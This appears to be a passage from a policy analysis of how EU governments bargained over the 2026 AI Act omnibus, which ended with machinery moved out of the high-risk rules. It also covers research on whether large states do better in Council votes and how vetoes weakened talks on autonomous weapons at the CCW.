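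The non-paper's criticism of the Machinery Regulation is slightly too harsh, because the regulation dates from 2023 and already has rules for safety components that use machine learning. The case for relying on product law was therefore stronger for machinery than for products covered by older laws, such as lifts.

### From the proposal to the failed trilogue

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 was much narrower than what the Parliament later wanted. The most urgent part of the proposal was a delay to the high-risk rules. Two months earlier, more governments had favoured a delay than opposed one, according to *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia opposed it, while Germany, France and Italy had not committed themselves.

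In February 2026, ten countries asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* names Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland among them. Those five have about two-thirds of the EU's population, so the group could have blocked any text. But the ten agreed only that the overlap was a problem. Spain wanted to keep machinery under the AI Act and soon became one of the main opponents of the Parliament's plan.

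The governments also disagreed about when the rules for high-risk systems should start to apply. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes written comments in which Greece suggested December 2027 for all high-risk systems and Czechia suggested August 2028. Several governments disliked a clause that would have let the Commission bring some duties forward, because companies could not have planned around it.

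The ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on 13 March. For AI in products, they added a requirement that the Commission publish guidance to keep compliance costs low, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. They left the product laws in Section A, while the position the Parliament adopted later that month would move all of them out. The first trilogue took place on 26 March.

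Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, reported "no support in the Council" for the transfer in its 17 April note to the ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). It warned that the transfer would largely exempt the products concerned from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Instead, it offered the Parliament a package of smaller changes. These included letting the Commission limit the AI Act's duties where a product law already had similar ones, and narrowing the definition of "safety component" so that fewer systems would be high-risk.

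The presidency also listed further concessions in case the Parliament refused. The last and largest was to transfer some product laws, and it gave machinery as the example. Cyprus was therefore considering the eventual compromise three weeks before the deal, but did not yet have backing for it.

Another possible concession was to ask the European standards bodies to work out when product laws needed additional AI requirements. A non-paper from Denmark, Slovenia and Spain asked for this in almost the same words as the presidency. It is undated, so the three states may have borrowed the presidency's wording, but the presidency credited "the suggestions of some delegations". By the end of April the idea was part of the Council's main offer. The three states have about 13% of the EU's population and could not block anything on their own, but they had apparently shaped that offer by supplying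 a usable text.

On 22 April the ambassadors discussed the options. A second Council of the EU note, dated 30 April, gives the presidency's assessment that there was "near unanimous opposition" to moving all or some of the laws. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) states only that the ambassadors prepared the trilogue and records no vote. But *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also found that governments largely opposed moving AI rules into product laws, though they were flexible on risk classification.

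The second trilogue began on 28 April and broke down after about 12 hours. According to the presidency, the Parliament briefly seemed about to accept the Council's "very generous" package but then called it insufficient.

### Could ten states have blocked the transfer?

The Council's notes do not name the opponents. Agence Europe's *‘AI omnibus’* lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary as examples. A list of ten that circulated online omits Hungary and adds Greece, Portugal, Romania and Latvia, but it is less certain because Agence Europe's report supports only six of the names.

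Even if all ten states were opposed, they were not a blocking minority. They were three short of the 13 that can block whatever their size. On the 2026 figures, which the Council of the European Union set in November 2025, they had about 29.2% of the EU's population and needed about 26 million more people to pass 35%. Their share was about 28.9% on the 2023 figures in the Council's earlier decision, and it rose mostly because Spain has grown.

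| State joining the ten | Combined share of the population, 2026 | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 48% | Yes |
| France | 44% | Yes |
| Italy | 42% | Yes |
| Poland | 37% | Yes |
| Belgium | 32% | No |

Of the remaining states, only Germany, France, Italy and Poland were large enough to complete the block alone. Germany wanted looser rules, so the realistic candidates were the other three. Belgium, the next largest, would have left the group well short. Three small states, such as Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus, could also have completed the block together by bringing the number of opponents to 13.

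Adding Hungary to the ten gives eleven states with about 31.3% of the population. They would still have needed one of the four large states, or any two others, to block.

### Why the Council could still refuse

The ten did not have to form a blocking minority, because they were not trying to stop a text that most governments wanted. The Council could accept the Parliament's transfer only with a qualified majority. If the ten had refused and all 17 other governments had agreed, it would have passed, with about 70.8% of the population. But 17 is only two more than the required 15, so Germany would have needed nearly all of them.

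According to the presidency, almost none of those governments supported the transfer. Counting only the states that publicly oppose a proposal can therefore badly understate the opposition, because governments have little reason to announce their position when they expect the proposal to fail.

Germany's voting weight was also of limited use, because it mainly gave Germany what Coleman calls the power to prevent action, and winning an exemption required the power to initiate action. A blocking coalition can keep a provision out of a law by refusing the whole text, as France, Germany and Italy threatened to do in 2023, but it cannot insert an exemption that the other governments reject.

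Germany could in theory have looked for three or more partners and blocked the omnibus until the others gave way on machinery. But that would also have blocked the postponement, which German industry wanted.

### What Germany obtained

The German government narrowed its request after the failed trilogue. On 30 April, at a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Cyprus, State Secretary Markus Richter recommended moving only "industrial regulation" out of Section A, according to Agence Europe. That day, the presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept one of four options. Three kept every law in Section A, and the fourth moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

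The ambassadors met again on 6 May, and negotiators reached a deal shortly after four the next morning. Under the deal, the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to machinery. Reuters (2026) reported that the change followed calls from Siemens and the Dutch company ASML. The exclusion benefits Siemens because much factory automation counts as machinery.

For machinery, the deal still requires an equivalent level of protection for health and safety under the product law, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain. According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. It will do so by delegated act, which is legislation that it adopts itself under powers from the Council and the Parliament. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani object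 that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

How much Germany gained depends on the rules the Commission writes. Manufacturers will mainly have gained a single procedure if it copies most of the AI Act's duties into the Machinery Regulation, or a real exemption if it writes lighter rules.

Toys, lifts and medical devices stayed under the AI Act. For these, the Parliament got a version of the mechanism that the Council had offered. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties because a product law gives equal or better protection. The presidency had listed this deadline as a separate concession, so the Parliament won both the deadline and the machinery exemption. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) includes a statement by the Commission that it was "deeply concerned"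 that the deadline would turn a continuing power into a one-time exercise.

The omnibus did not include the medical device exemption that Germany had already sought in 2024. But the Commission has proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules and said the omnibus did not affect that plan.

The German government had hoped for more but decided to approve the deal, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). EU ambassadors approved it on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

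Employment ministers, who happened to be meeting in Luxembourg, adopted the law on 29 June. Belgium was the only government to attach a statement. Belgium said its support depended on a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it did not mention machinery.

### The default outcome had reversed

Deadlock would have kept new duties out of EU law in 2023, but in 2026 it would have let existing ones take effect.

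| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the objectors wanted | To keep duties out of a draft | To remove duties from an existing law |
| Result of deadlock | No rules for foundation models | High-risk duties from 2 August 2026 |
| Who could afford deadlock | Governments that wanted lighter rules | Governments that wanted stricter rules |
| What the objectors needed in the Council | A blocking coalition | A qualified majority |

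The AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2026 applied to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. AI in regulated products, including industrial products, had until 2 August 2027. The omnibus postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. If the talks had failed, employers and software companies would have faced the new duties first, while Siemens would have had another year to seek an exemption.

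This helps explain why the Parliament's centre-right could hold out in April even though it also wanted the postponement. If the talks had failed, other companies would have been hurt first, and many of them wanted the Council to settle quickly. The ambassadors had expressed a "clear wish" for swift agreement in February, so the Parliament knew the governments were in a hurry.

But the deadline put pressure on both sides. The centre-right had promised businesses relief and would have had to explain why none came. Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak said after the failed trilogue that companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos". The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) notes that the institutions still had to hold their final votes and publish the law before August, which left only a few weeks for another attempt. The compromise on one product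 law is consistent with both sides needing a deal before the deadline.

The reversal should have favoured Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia, which wanted strict rules. They had opposed a delay, so they had less to lose than most states if the talks collapsed. But the Council negotiates as one body and most governments wanted the delay, so the four could not fully use this advantage. To stop the final deal, they would have needed a blocking minority, which they did not have.

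### Influence through a party family

A government isolated in the Council can still pursue its aims in the Parliament, where members sit by party. Merz's CDU belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which wanted to move all industrial sectors to a lighter regime. The liberal group Renew and the European Conservatives and Reformists also wanted cuts, and Digital Watch reports that the three groups together came close to a majority.

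The voting rules make this route easier in some ways. Germany would have needed a qualified majority to get the transfer into the Council's position. In the Parliament, its supporters needed only more votes for than against, and abstentions did not count. Germany holds 96 of the 720 seats, but its government could also rely on members from countries whose governments opposed the plan. The EPP's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, is Swedish.

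Once the Parliament had adopted the transfer as its position, the other governments could no longer defeat it by outvoting Germany. They had to either concede something to the Parliament or lose the postponement.

Van Sparrentak called the breakdown a "German EPP coup together with the far right". But the timing suggests that Merz did not start it, since the Parliament adopted its position in March, weeks before his promise in Hannover. He and the EPP may have shared the same views about regulation and responded to the same companies. His intervention probably mattered more in late April, when it gave the Parliament's negotiators reason to expect the largest member state to back them if they refused the Council's offer.

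Merz's own coalition was also divided. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises a letter that the Social Democrats in the German parliament, Merz's coalition partner, sent to their European colleagues the day before the trilogue. The Social Democrats urged their colleagues to oppose the changes, which they said would help foreign companies more than European ones. A split of this kind often makes Germany abstain in the Council, but each party could argue for its own position in the Parliament, so the chancellor's party did not need its partner's consent there.

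The Parliament's negotiating team was also divided. Michael McNamara, who led the work with Kokalari, warned that moving the rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, said it would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to explore alternatives. These doubts may have made it easier for the Parliament to settle for machinery alone.

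The companies' role is harder to establish. Siemens argued publicly for the change and got much of what it wanted on machinery. Bosch had a similar interest, since its power tools count as machinery, but it does not appear in these accounts of the talks. The Netherlands opposed the transfer even though it would have helped ASML, the country's most valuable technology company, which is evidence against assuming that governments speak for their national champions.

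France and Germany could not have used this route in 2023, when the Parliament was united against exempting the most powerful models. The June 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, which made the route available in 2026. Before the next elections, due in 2029, the Commission plans a Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. Digital Watch expects the broader changes to industrial AI rules to come up again in that review.

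## Do states that can block get more of what they want?

France and Germany can block EU laws more easily than almost any other state, and they got part of what they asked for in the AI negotiations. Two cases cannot show whether that is usual, but political scientists have compared governments' aims with the results on hundreds of disputed points in other EU laws. Large states did not get closer to their aims than small states did, and France and Germany ended up further from theirs than most small states. But a government can move a law a long way toward its aims and still dislike the result, so these findings do not prove that blocking power is useless.

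### How often governments vote no

The Council publishes its final votes on laws. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, covers more than 1,300 public votes from December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, to September 2023. No government voted against in almost 83% of them, and every government voted in favour in 64%. The 64% figure is the better guide to blocking, because the 83% figure includes votes in which governments abstained.

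Full agreement has become rarer since then. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the Brussels consultancy EUmatrix, covers more than 1,700 decisions up to March 2025. Over 70% of decisions were unanimous from 2020 to 2022, during the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine, but the share has since dropped below 60%. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) adds the rest of 2025 and reports the same trend. Von Ondarza (2025), in *EU Analytics November 2025 review*, however, describes the year to August 2025 as one of high consensus. These findings may differ because of how votes are counted, since the SWP database, which von Ondarza helped to build, treats a vote with abstentions but no opposition as consensus.

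The United Kingdom used to be the main dissenter. According to SWP, the other states outvoted it 167 times, in 16% of the votes held while it was a member. Since Brexit, Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria have been outvoted most often. Hungary has also used the most vetoes where unanimity applies, with 21 of the 48 counted by Michal Ovádek of University College London, followed by Poland with seven (Euronews, 2026). Hungary's record may not continue, because its long-serving prime minister, Viktor Orbán, has since lost power (Table.Media, *Why there will be no end to the unanimity requirement*, 2026).

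A state's size does not explain how often it votes no. Kirpsza (2021), in *A colossus with feet of clay*, counted 1,146 votes on laws between December 2009 and July 2019. Germany voted against or abstained 55 times, more than any state except the UK and Austria, while France did so least often of the 28 members. SWP found that the other governments first outvoted France and Germany together in March 2024, on the Platform Work Directive.

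These records leave out most of the bargaining. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues explain in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that the Council does not publish its votes on negotiating positions, so the data mostly cover votes on the final compromise. They therefore omit the split over foundation models in November 2023 and the block that four states formed in Coreper in February 2024.

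### Two explanations for the consensus

One explanation is that governments accommodate each other. In 2005, the political scientist Dorothee Heisenberg described consensus as an informal institution of the Council that influences decisions alongside the formal voting rules. In this account, a state that feels strongly enough can hold up an agreement even if it lacks the votes to block it. Governments also give way on matters they care little about and expect the favour to be returned later. No government loses badly or often, so governments have little reason to vote against proposals.

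Stéphanie Novak argues in *The Silence of Ministers* (2013) that governments avoid formal votes because a vote would identify the opponents and make negotiation harder. Ministers who are unhappy with a law also tend to keep quiet about it, since they expect voters at home to blame them for failing to defend the national interest. In *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (2014), she adds that ministers can usually tell when they are going to lose. The voting rule therefore affects the outcome even without a vote, because once the presidency has a qualified majority, the remaining governments can only accept what is on offer or lose in public.

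If Novak is right, the occasional no vote needs explaining. Ehin mentions that a minister may vote no to address voters at home or, as a study by Daniel Finke suggests, to carry out a threat to oppose the law so that other governments will believe the next one.

The voting records give the accommodation theory some support. SWP finds that governments are reluctant to outvote four or more states even when they have the votes. It found no case in which the others outvoted Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia together, although those four have only about 14% of the EU's population and cannot block a law by themselves. SWP infers that negotiations continue when all four object. But the final votes would look the same if the four seldom objected to the same law, or if some of them gave up once they saw they were losing. To tell accommodation from silent defeat, researchers need to know what governments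 originally wanted.

### Measuring what each government got

The main source on this question is the Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU) dataset. Its researchers interviewed officials who had followed the negotiations closely, mostly from the Commission and from member states' missions in Brussels. The officials identified the main disputes in each proposal. For each dispute, they set the most extreme demands at 0 and 100 and placed every government's preferred result, and the final result, on that scale. They also rated how important the dispute was to each government, from 0 to 100.

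The first version of the dataset on EU decision-making covered 162 issues in 66 proposals from 1999 to 2001. *A new dataset on decision-making in the European Union* (Thomson, Arregui and colleagues, 2012) introduced the second version, which covers 331 issues in 125 proposals. The third extends to 2019 and covers 363 issues in 141 proposals, based on 494 interviews, according to *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2025). It is the largest dataset of its kind, though only 16 of the proposals come from its last ten years or so.

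A common way to measure success is to calculate how much each government lost:

loss = |preferred result − actual result| × importance / 100

A loss of 0 means the government got exactly what it wanted, or did not care. Golub's *How the European Union does not work* illustrates the method with a dispute about honey. Some northern governments wanted no compulsory label of origin (position 0), while southern ones wanted a label naming the region (position 100). The final law, placed at 80, required a country label for honey from outside the EU and let producers name the region under certain conditions.

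| State | Preferred result | Importance | Distance from the law | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 70 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 20 | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| France | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 40 | 80 | 32 |

Germany ended up three times as far from its preferred result as France, but its loss was smaller because it hardly cared about honey labels. If Germany had cared as much as France, its loss from the same law would have been 48. Like the strategic power index, the score measures success rather than influence, so Austria's perfect result does not show that it shaped the law.

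### Large states do no better than small ones

Golub used the first version of the dataset, from when the EU had 15 members. He compared each of the four large states (France, Germany, Italy and the UK) with each of the 11 others. The large state did not do significantly better in any of the 44 pairs. The small state did better in seven, or in 14 if estimates replace missing government positions. France did worst, with significantly higher losses than Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland. Finland's average loss was about nine points lower than France's on the 100-point scale.

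Earlier studies of the same data found that almost all states did equally well. Golub got a different answer partly because those studies measured distance without accounting for how much each government cared. He also compared states issue by issue, which picks up small but consistent differences that separate averages can hide.

He then ran regressions to see which characteristics were associated with higher or lower losses. The table shows his results converted to the 100-point scale. "No clear effect" means chance could easily explain the result.

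| Characteristic | Effect on loss under qualified majority | Effect on loss under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Position 10 points more extreme | 4.3 higher | 7.3 higher |
| Holding the Council presidency | 4.2 lower | 4.3 lower |
| One point more on an index of working contacts | 2.9 lower | No clear effect |
| Taking a position on 10% more of the issues | 4.7 higher | No clear effect |
| Being France | 7.4 higher | No clear effect |
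| Being Germany | 3.7 higher | No clear effect |
| Being Italy or the UK | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Distance from the Commission's position | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The presidency gives a state a modest advantage, but with 27 members each state holds it only once every 13 and a half years. Working contacts with other states also help. An index of these contacts, based on asking national officials which other states they cooperate with most, ranged from 0.54 to 3.72 among the then 15 members.

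More surprisingly, agreeing with the Commission did not help, even though it writes the proposals. One reason may be that the Commission itself often doesn't get its way. In Kirpsza's analysis of the second version of the dataset, the Commission had the highest average loss of the 29 participants, followed by France and then Germany.

Golub's regressions do not include a voting power index, so they test the effect of size only through the separate figures for the four large states. Kirpsza compares success with voting power more directly and finds the reverse of what the indices would suggest. Of the six states with the most voting power, all but the UK (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) were among the least successful.

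Kirpsza's results mostly confirm Golub's, although the two studies cover many of the same laws. Germany's average loss from 1999 to 2009 was 23 points, compared with 20 for the other states. Germany did significantly worse than 12 of them and significantly better than none. Its average loss was almost the same before and after the 2004 enlargement, so the result does not depend on the years Golub studied. But the differences between states are small, with nearly all averages between 15 and 25 points.

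The gap was much wider in the reform of the eurozone after the debt crisis. On 20 disputed issues in EU laws from 2010 to 2015, Germany's average loss was about 42 points, compared with 22 for the other states. Germany was the least successful of all 28 states, with or without weighting for importance, although many people thought it had dictated the terms.

### Which explanation fits better?

In Golub's data, losses did not even out over many laws, as they should have if accommodation protected everyone. He also points out that France and Germany did badly under qualified majority but not when every state had a veto. Golub takes this to mean that governments negotiate with the vote in mind even if they never hold one, which is close to Novak's view.

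By Golub's own margins of error, the difference between the two rules is of borderline statistical significance for France and could easily be due to chance for Germany.

France's behaviour is better evidence for Novak. It had some of the highest losses of any state from 1999 to 2009, and again in the eurozone reforms, yet it almost never votes against a law. If France rarely voted no because it was getting its way, its losses should be low. It may prefer a disappointing law to none. *The impact of the UK's withdrawal on the institutional set-up* (Besselink, Swider and Michel, 2019) describes France's reluctance to vote no as a tradition. It also notes that the possibility of a blocking minority can be a powerful bargaining chip before a vote, which the voting record would not show.

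Each explanation may apply only in some cases. Governments may try hard to include a group of four or more states but pay little attention to a state that objects alone.

### How a powerful state can end up with a poor score

Kirpsza thinks Germany did badly because its positions were more extreme than any other state's and it cared more about them. Both are correlated with higher losses, but part of that is arithmetic. Importance is one of the two numbers multiplied to get the loss, so a government that cares more will have a higher loss from the same law. And if most laws end up near the middle, a government that starts far from the middle will usually finish far from the result.

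A state can be both the most influential and the least satisfied. Suppose one large state wants 100 on some scale and three small ones want 30, 40 and 50. All care equally about the result, and the large state counts for twice as much as each small one. If the result is the weighted average, it is (2 × 100 + 30 + 40 + 50) / 5 = 64. The large state is 36 points from what it wanted, further than any of the others. But the result would have been 40 without it, so it moved the result by 24 points, while no small state moved it by more than 8.5.

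Huhe, Naurin and Thomson's *Don't cry for me Britannia* used a model of this kind to estimate the UK's effect on 158 issues from 2004 to 2008, calculating the results with and without the UK. Without the UK, most results changed only a little, but overall there was more regulation and higher subsidies. In a second model, based on the formal voting procedure, removing the UK changed the result on only 5% of issues. The weighted-average model has predicted real outcomes better than models of the procedure, but it cannot prove that large states have more influence, because researchers give those states more weight from the start.

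Large states can also keep each other from getting what they want. Kirpsza reports that in a dispute over opening national postal services to competition, Germany wanted a 2009 deadline, while France wanted an unspecified date after 2010. The final law set a deadline of the end of 2010 and gave some countries two more years, as Austria and Denmark had asked. Germany's loss was 40 and France's was 54.

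According to Huhe and colleagues, the weighted average follows from bargaining theory only if all participants regard failure as extremely bad. A government that is content with no law should be able to get more than its weight suggests. However, Golub reports that models which treat the status quo as important have predicted EU decisions less accurately. That counts somewhat against the emphasis on default outcomes in accounts of the AI negotiations. Perhaps in most disputes all governments want some law and disagree only about its content, but this was less clear for foundation models in 2023.

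### What the dataset leaves out

The positions and importance ratings are officials' judgements. Researchers check them against documents and further interviews, but Bicchi and Arregui say it is impossible to put a margin of error on them. The importance ratings are especially rough because nobody asked the officials to rank all the issues against each other, so a score of 80 for honey may not mean the same as 80 for immigration.

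Governments may also exaggerate their demands. If Germany demands more than it wants to pull the compromise towards its position, its calculated loss will be too high. Golub cites Robert Thomson's finding that the recorded positions mostly reflected real preferences, but Kirpsza still considers exaggeration possible.

The selection of laws probably does more to hide the influence of large states. The dataset covers only proposals that the Commission made and that governments disagreed about. If the Commission drops an idea because it expects Germany and France to block it, the dataset misses their influence. Kirpsza's eurozone study has a similar gap. He had to leave out Eurobonds, a plan for joint government borrowing, because the data recorded no outcome for it. Germany opposed Eurobonds, and governments did not adopt them during the crisis, which was arguably Germany's greatest success.

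Most of the laws also predate today's voting rule. Until November 2014 each state had a fixed number of votes, and the present system gives the largest states more power. Brexit then made it easier for the largest states to form small blocking coalitions. They might do better now than in these studies, although Arregui Moreno, writing ten years after the Brexit referendum, thinks France and Germany have struggled to use their stronger position. The fourth version of the dataset, *DEU IV*, spans 2019 to 2024, when the EU negotiated the AI Act, but it covers the groups in the European Parliament and not the individual governments in the Council, so it will not show whether the largest states now do better.

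### What to expect for AI laws

On this evidence, a large state with an isolated position should be able to move an AI law towards what it wants but still finish well short, which is roughly what happened in both AI negotiations. Governments with a national AI champion are particularly likely to have a high measured loss, because they care a great deal about the rules and often ask for more than others will accept. Their loss can be high even when they win something valuable for their company.

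Smaller states have a reasonable chance of doing well if they take moderate positions and work closely with other governments, as Denmark and Slovenia did in 2026. Holding the presidency should help too, though Spain still had to give up its proposed audits in 2023.

These are tendencies across many laws and leave a lot of room for exceptions. Under qualified majority, the variables in Golub's regression together account for only about a fifth of the variation in governments' losses.

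## How do a few states hold back AI rules where consensus is required?

Where consensus is required, any government can block a text alone, whereas even Germany and France need partners to block an EU law. Only a few governments have used this veto power against AI rules.

A state has a veto when the rules prevent other governments from adopting a stronger text over its objection. A state without a veto can still get the text weakened by threatening to stay out, if the others think the treaty would be worth little without that state. The threat looks much like a veto from outside, since most governments end up with weaker rules than they wanted either way.

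### What a threat to stay out is worth

Suppose companies in country A build 70% of the world's most capable AI models and companies elsewhere build the rest. The other countries can adopt a strict treaty that A will refuse to join, or a weaker one that A will accept. The strict treaty eliminates a given risk from the models it covers, while the weaker one removes only a share of that risk, *s*.

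Without A, the strict treaty removes 30% of the total risk. The weaker treaty covers every model and removes a share *s* of the total risk. The others are therefore better off with the weaker treaty whenever *s* is above 30%, so A can bargain away up to 70% of the treaty's strength before the others would do better without A.

That calculation assumes that A will ratify the weaker treaty. Governments sign treaties and then fail to ratify them, often because they lose office first. If A ratifies with probability *p*, the weaker treaty removes *s* × (0.3 + 0.7*p*) of the risk on average, and the others should accept it only if *s* is greater than 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*p*).

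| Chance that A ratifies | Least strength the others should accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 0% | 100% |

The example leaves out a good deal, such as companies moving to A to escape the strict rules, which would give A more bargaining power. But it shows why a threat to stay out, unlike a veto, depends on how much of the regulated activity the state hosts and on whether the other states believe it will join if they concede.

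### The veto on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. By long-standing practice, its 128 members decide by consensus.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human input, since 2014. They meet in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all members despite its name. In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group could therefore draft parts of a treaty but could not decide that there would be one. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according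 to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), an article by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban.

The mandate ran out in 2026, and the group's last session in September went badly for those states. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation that found, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft. The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do next.

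Russia held up the conference on its first day, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over the rights of observers. States must agree by consensus on the agenda as well as the result, so a state that wants no decision can use up the time for reaching one.

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said outside closed meetings.

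| Stage of the conference | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
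| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair, Julien Thöni, said the members would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The members have not yet decided whether it will be binding, and any one of them can veto that decision too.

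Løvold calls the process non-committal, which is fair, but the new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the experts could work only on elements of an instrument, and now they are to work on the instrument itself. Russia could have blocked even that change. It may have preferred weak talks to none, because a complete failure would have given the other states a reason to negotiate in a forum where Russia had no veto.

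Russia clearly used a veto here. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, and it objected to particular words until they were removed. The American role is harder to assess because Russia's refusal made it unnecessary for the United States to block anything in the final hours, and nobody can tell whether it would have done so alone. American opposition still helped Russia, because a government that objects alongside a great power suffers less diplomatic damage than one that objects by itself.

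Russia used a veto even though a new protocol would not have bound Russia without its consent. A treaty can still affect states that never join. It can make a weapon disreputable, discourage other countries from buying it, and give courts and allies a standard to cite. A government that expects to use or sell autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to block the treaty.

The veto only partly explains why the majority made so many concessions. The states that wanted a treaty could have ended the conference without agreement and written one among themselves, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. Most of them instead kept looking for wording that Russia and the United States could accept. A plausible reason is that a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would leave many of those weapons uncovered. The threat to stay out may therefore have kept the majority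 negotiating in a forum where Russia also had a veto.

### The same subject at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes first, and the full Assembly usually votes some weeks later.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
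|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The names for 2023 come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. For 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the tally and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre names the opponents. The 2025 figures are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution again had 163 states in favour in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

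These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to work towards completing the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations", rather than opening negotiations itself. That sent the matter back to the forum where Russia could veto it. Stop Killer Robots complained that the text was modest and did not provide for further consultations in New York. A government could vote for it and still oppose binding rules. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023 and 2024, yet under President Biden it was already arguing for voluntary principles instead of a treaty. A better measure of support is the roughly 100 states, out of 128, that asked for binding rules in Geneva.

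Russia's representative explained its 2023 vote by calling the draft unbalanced because it discussed only risks, according to TechInformed. The representative said autonomous weapons could be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors, which suggests that Russia expects to use them.

A large arms industry does not by itself make a country an opponent. Of the ten largest arms exporters of 2020 to 2024 listed by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution in December 2025, and China abstained. The other six (France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Spain and South Korea) did neither. Burundi and Belarus, a close ally of Russia, also voted no, though neither has a comparable industry. India has a large army and a growing arms industry, but it moved from opposing the resolution in 2023 to abstaining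 in 2024, and did neither in 2025.

Self-interest explains the vote on another resolution from December 2025 much better. The resolution demanded that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no, compared with three of the Assembly's other 184 members.

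France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to the Assembly making demands about their nuclear forces rather than to the principle itself. A third text, on military AI in general, called only for informal discussions in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, but France and the United Kingdom did not.

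### The Council of Europe's convention

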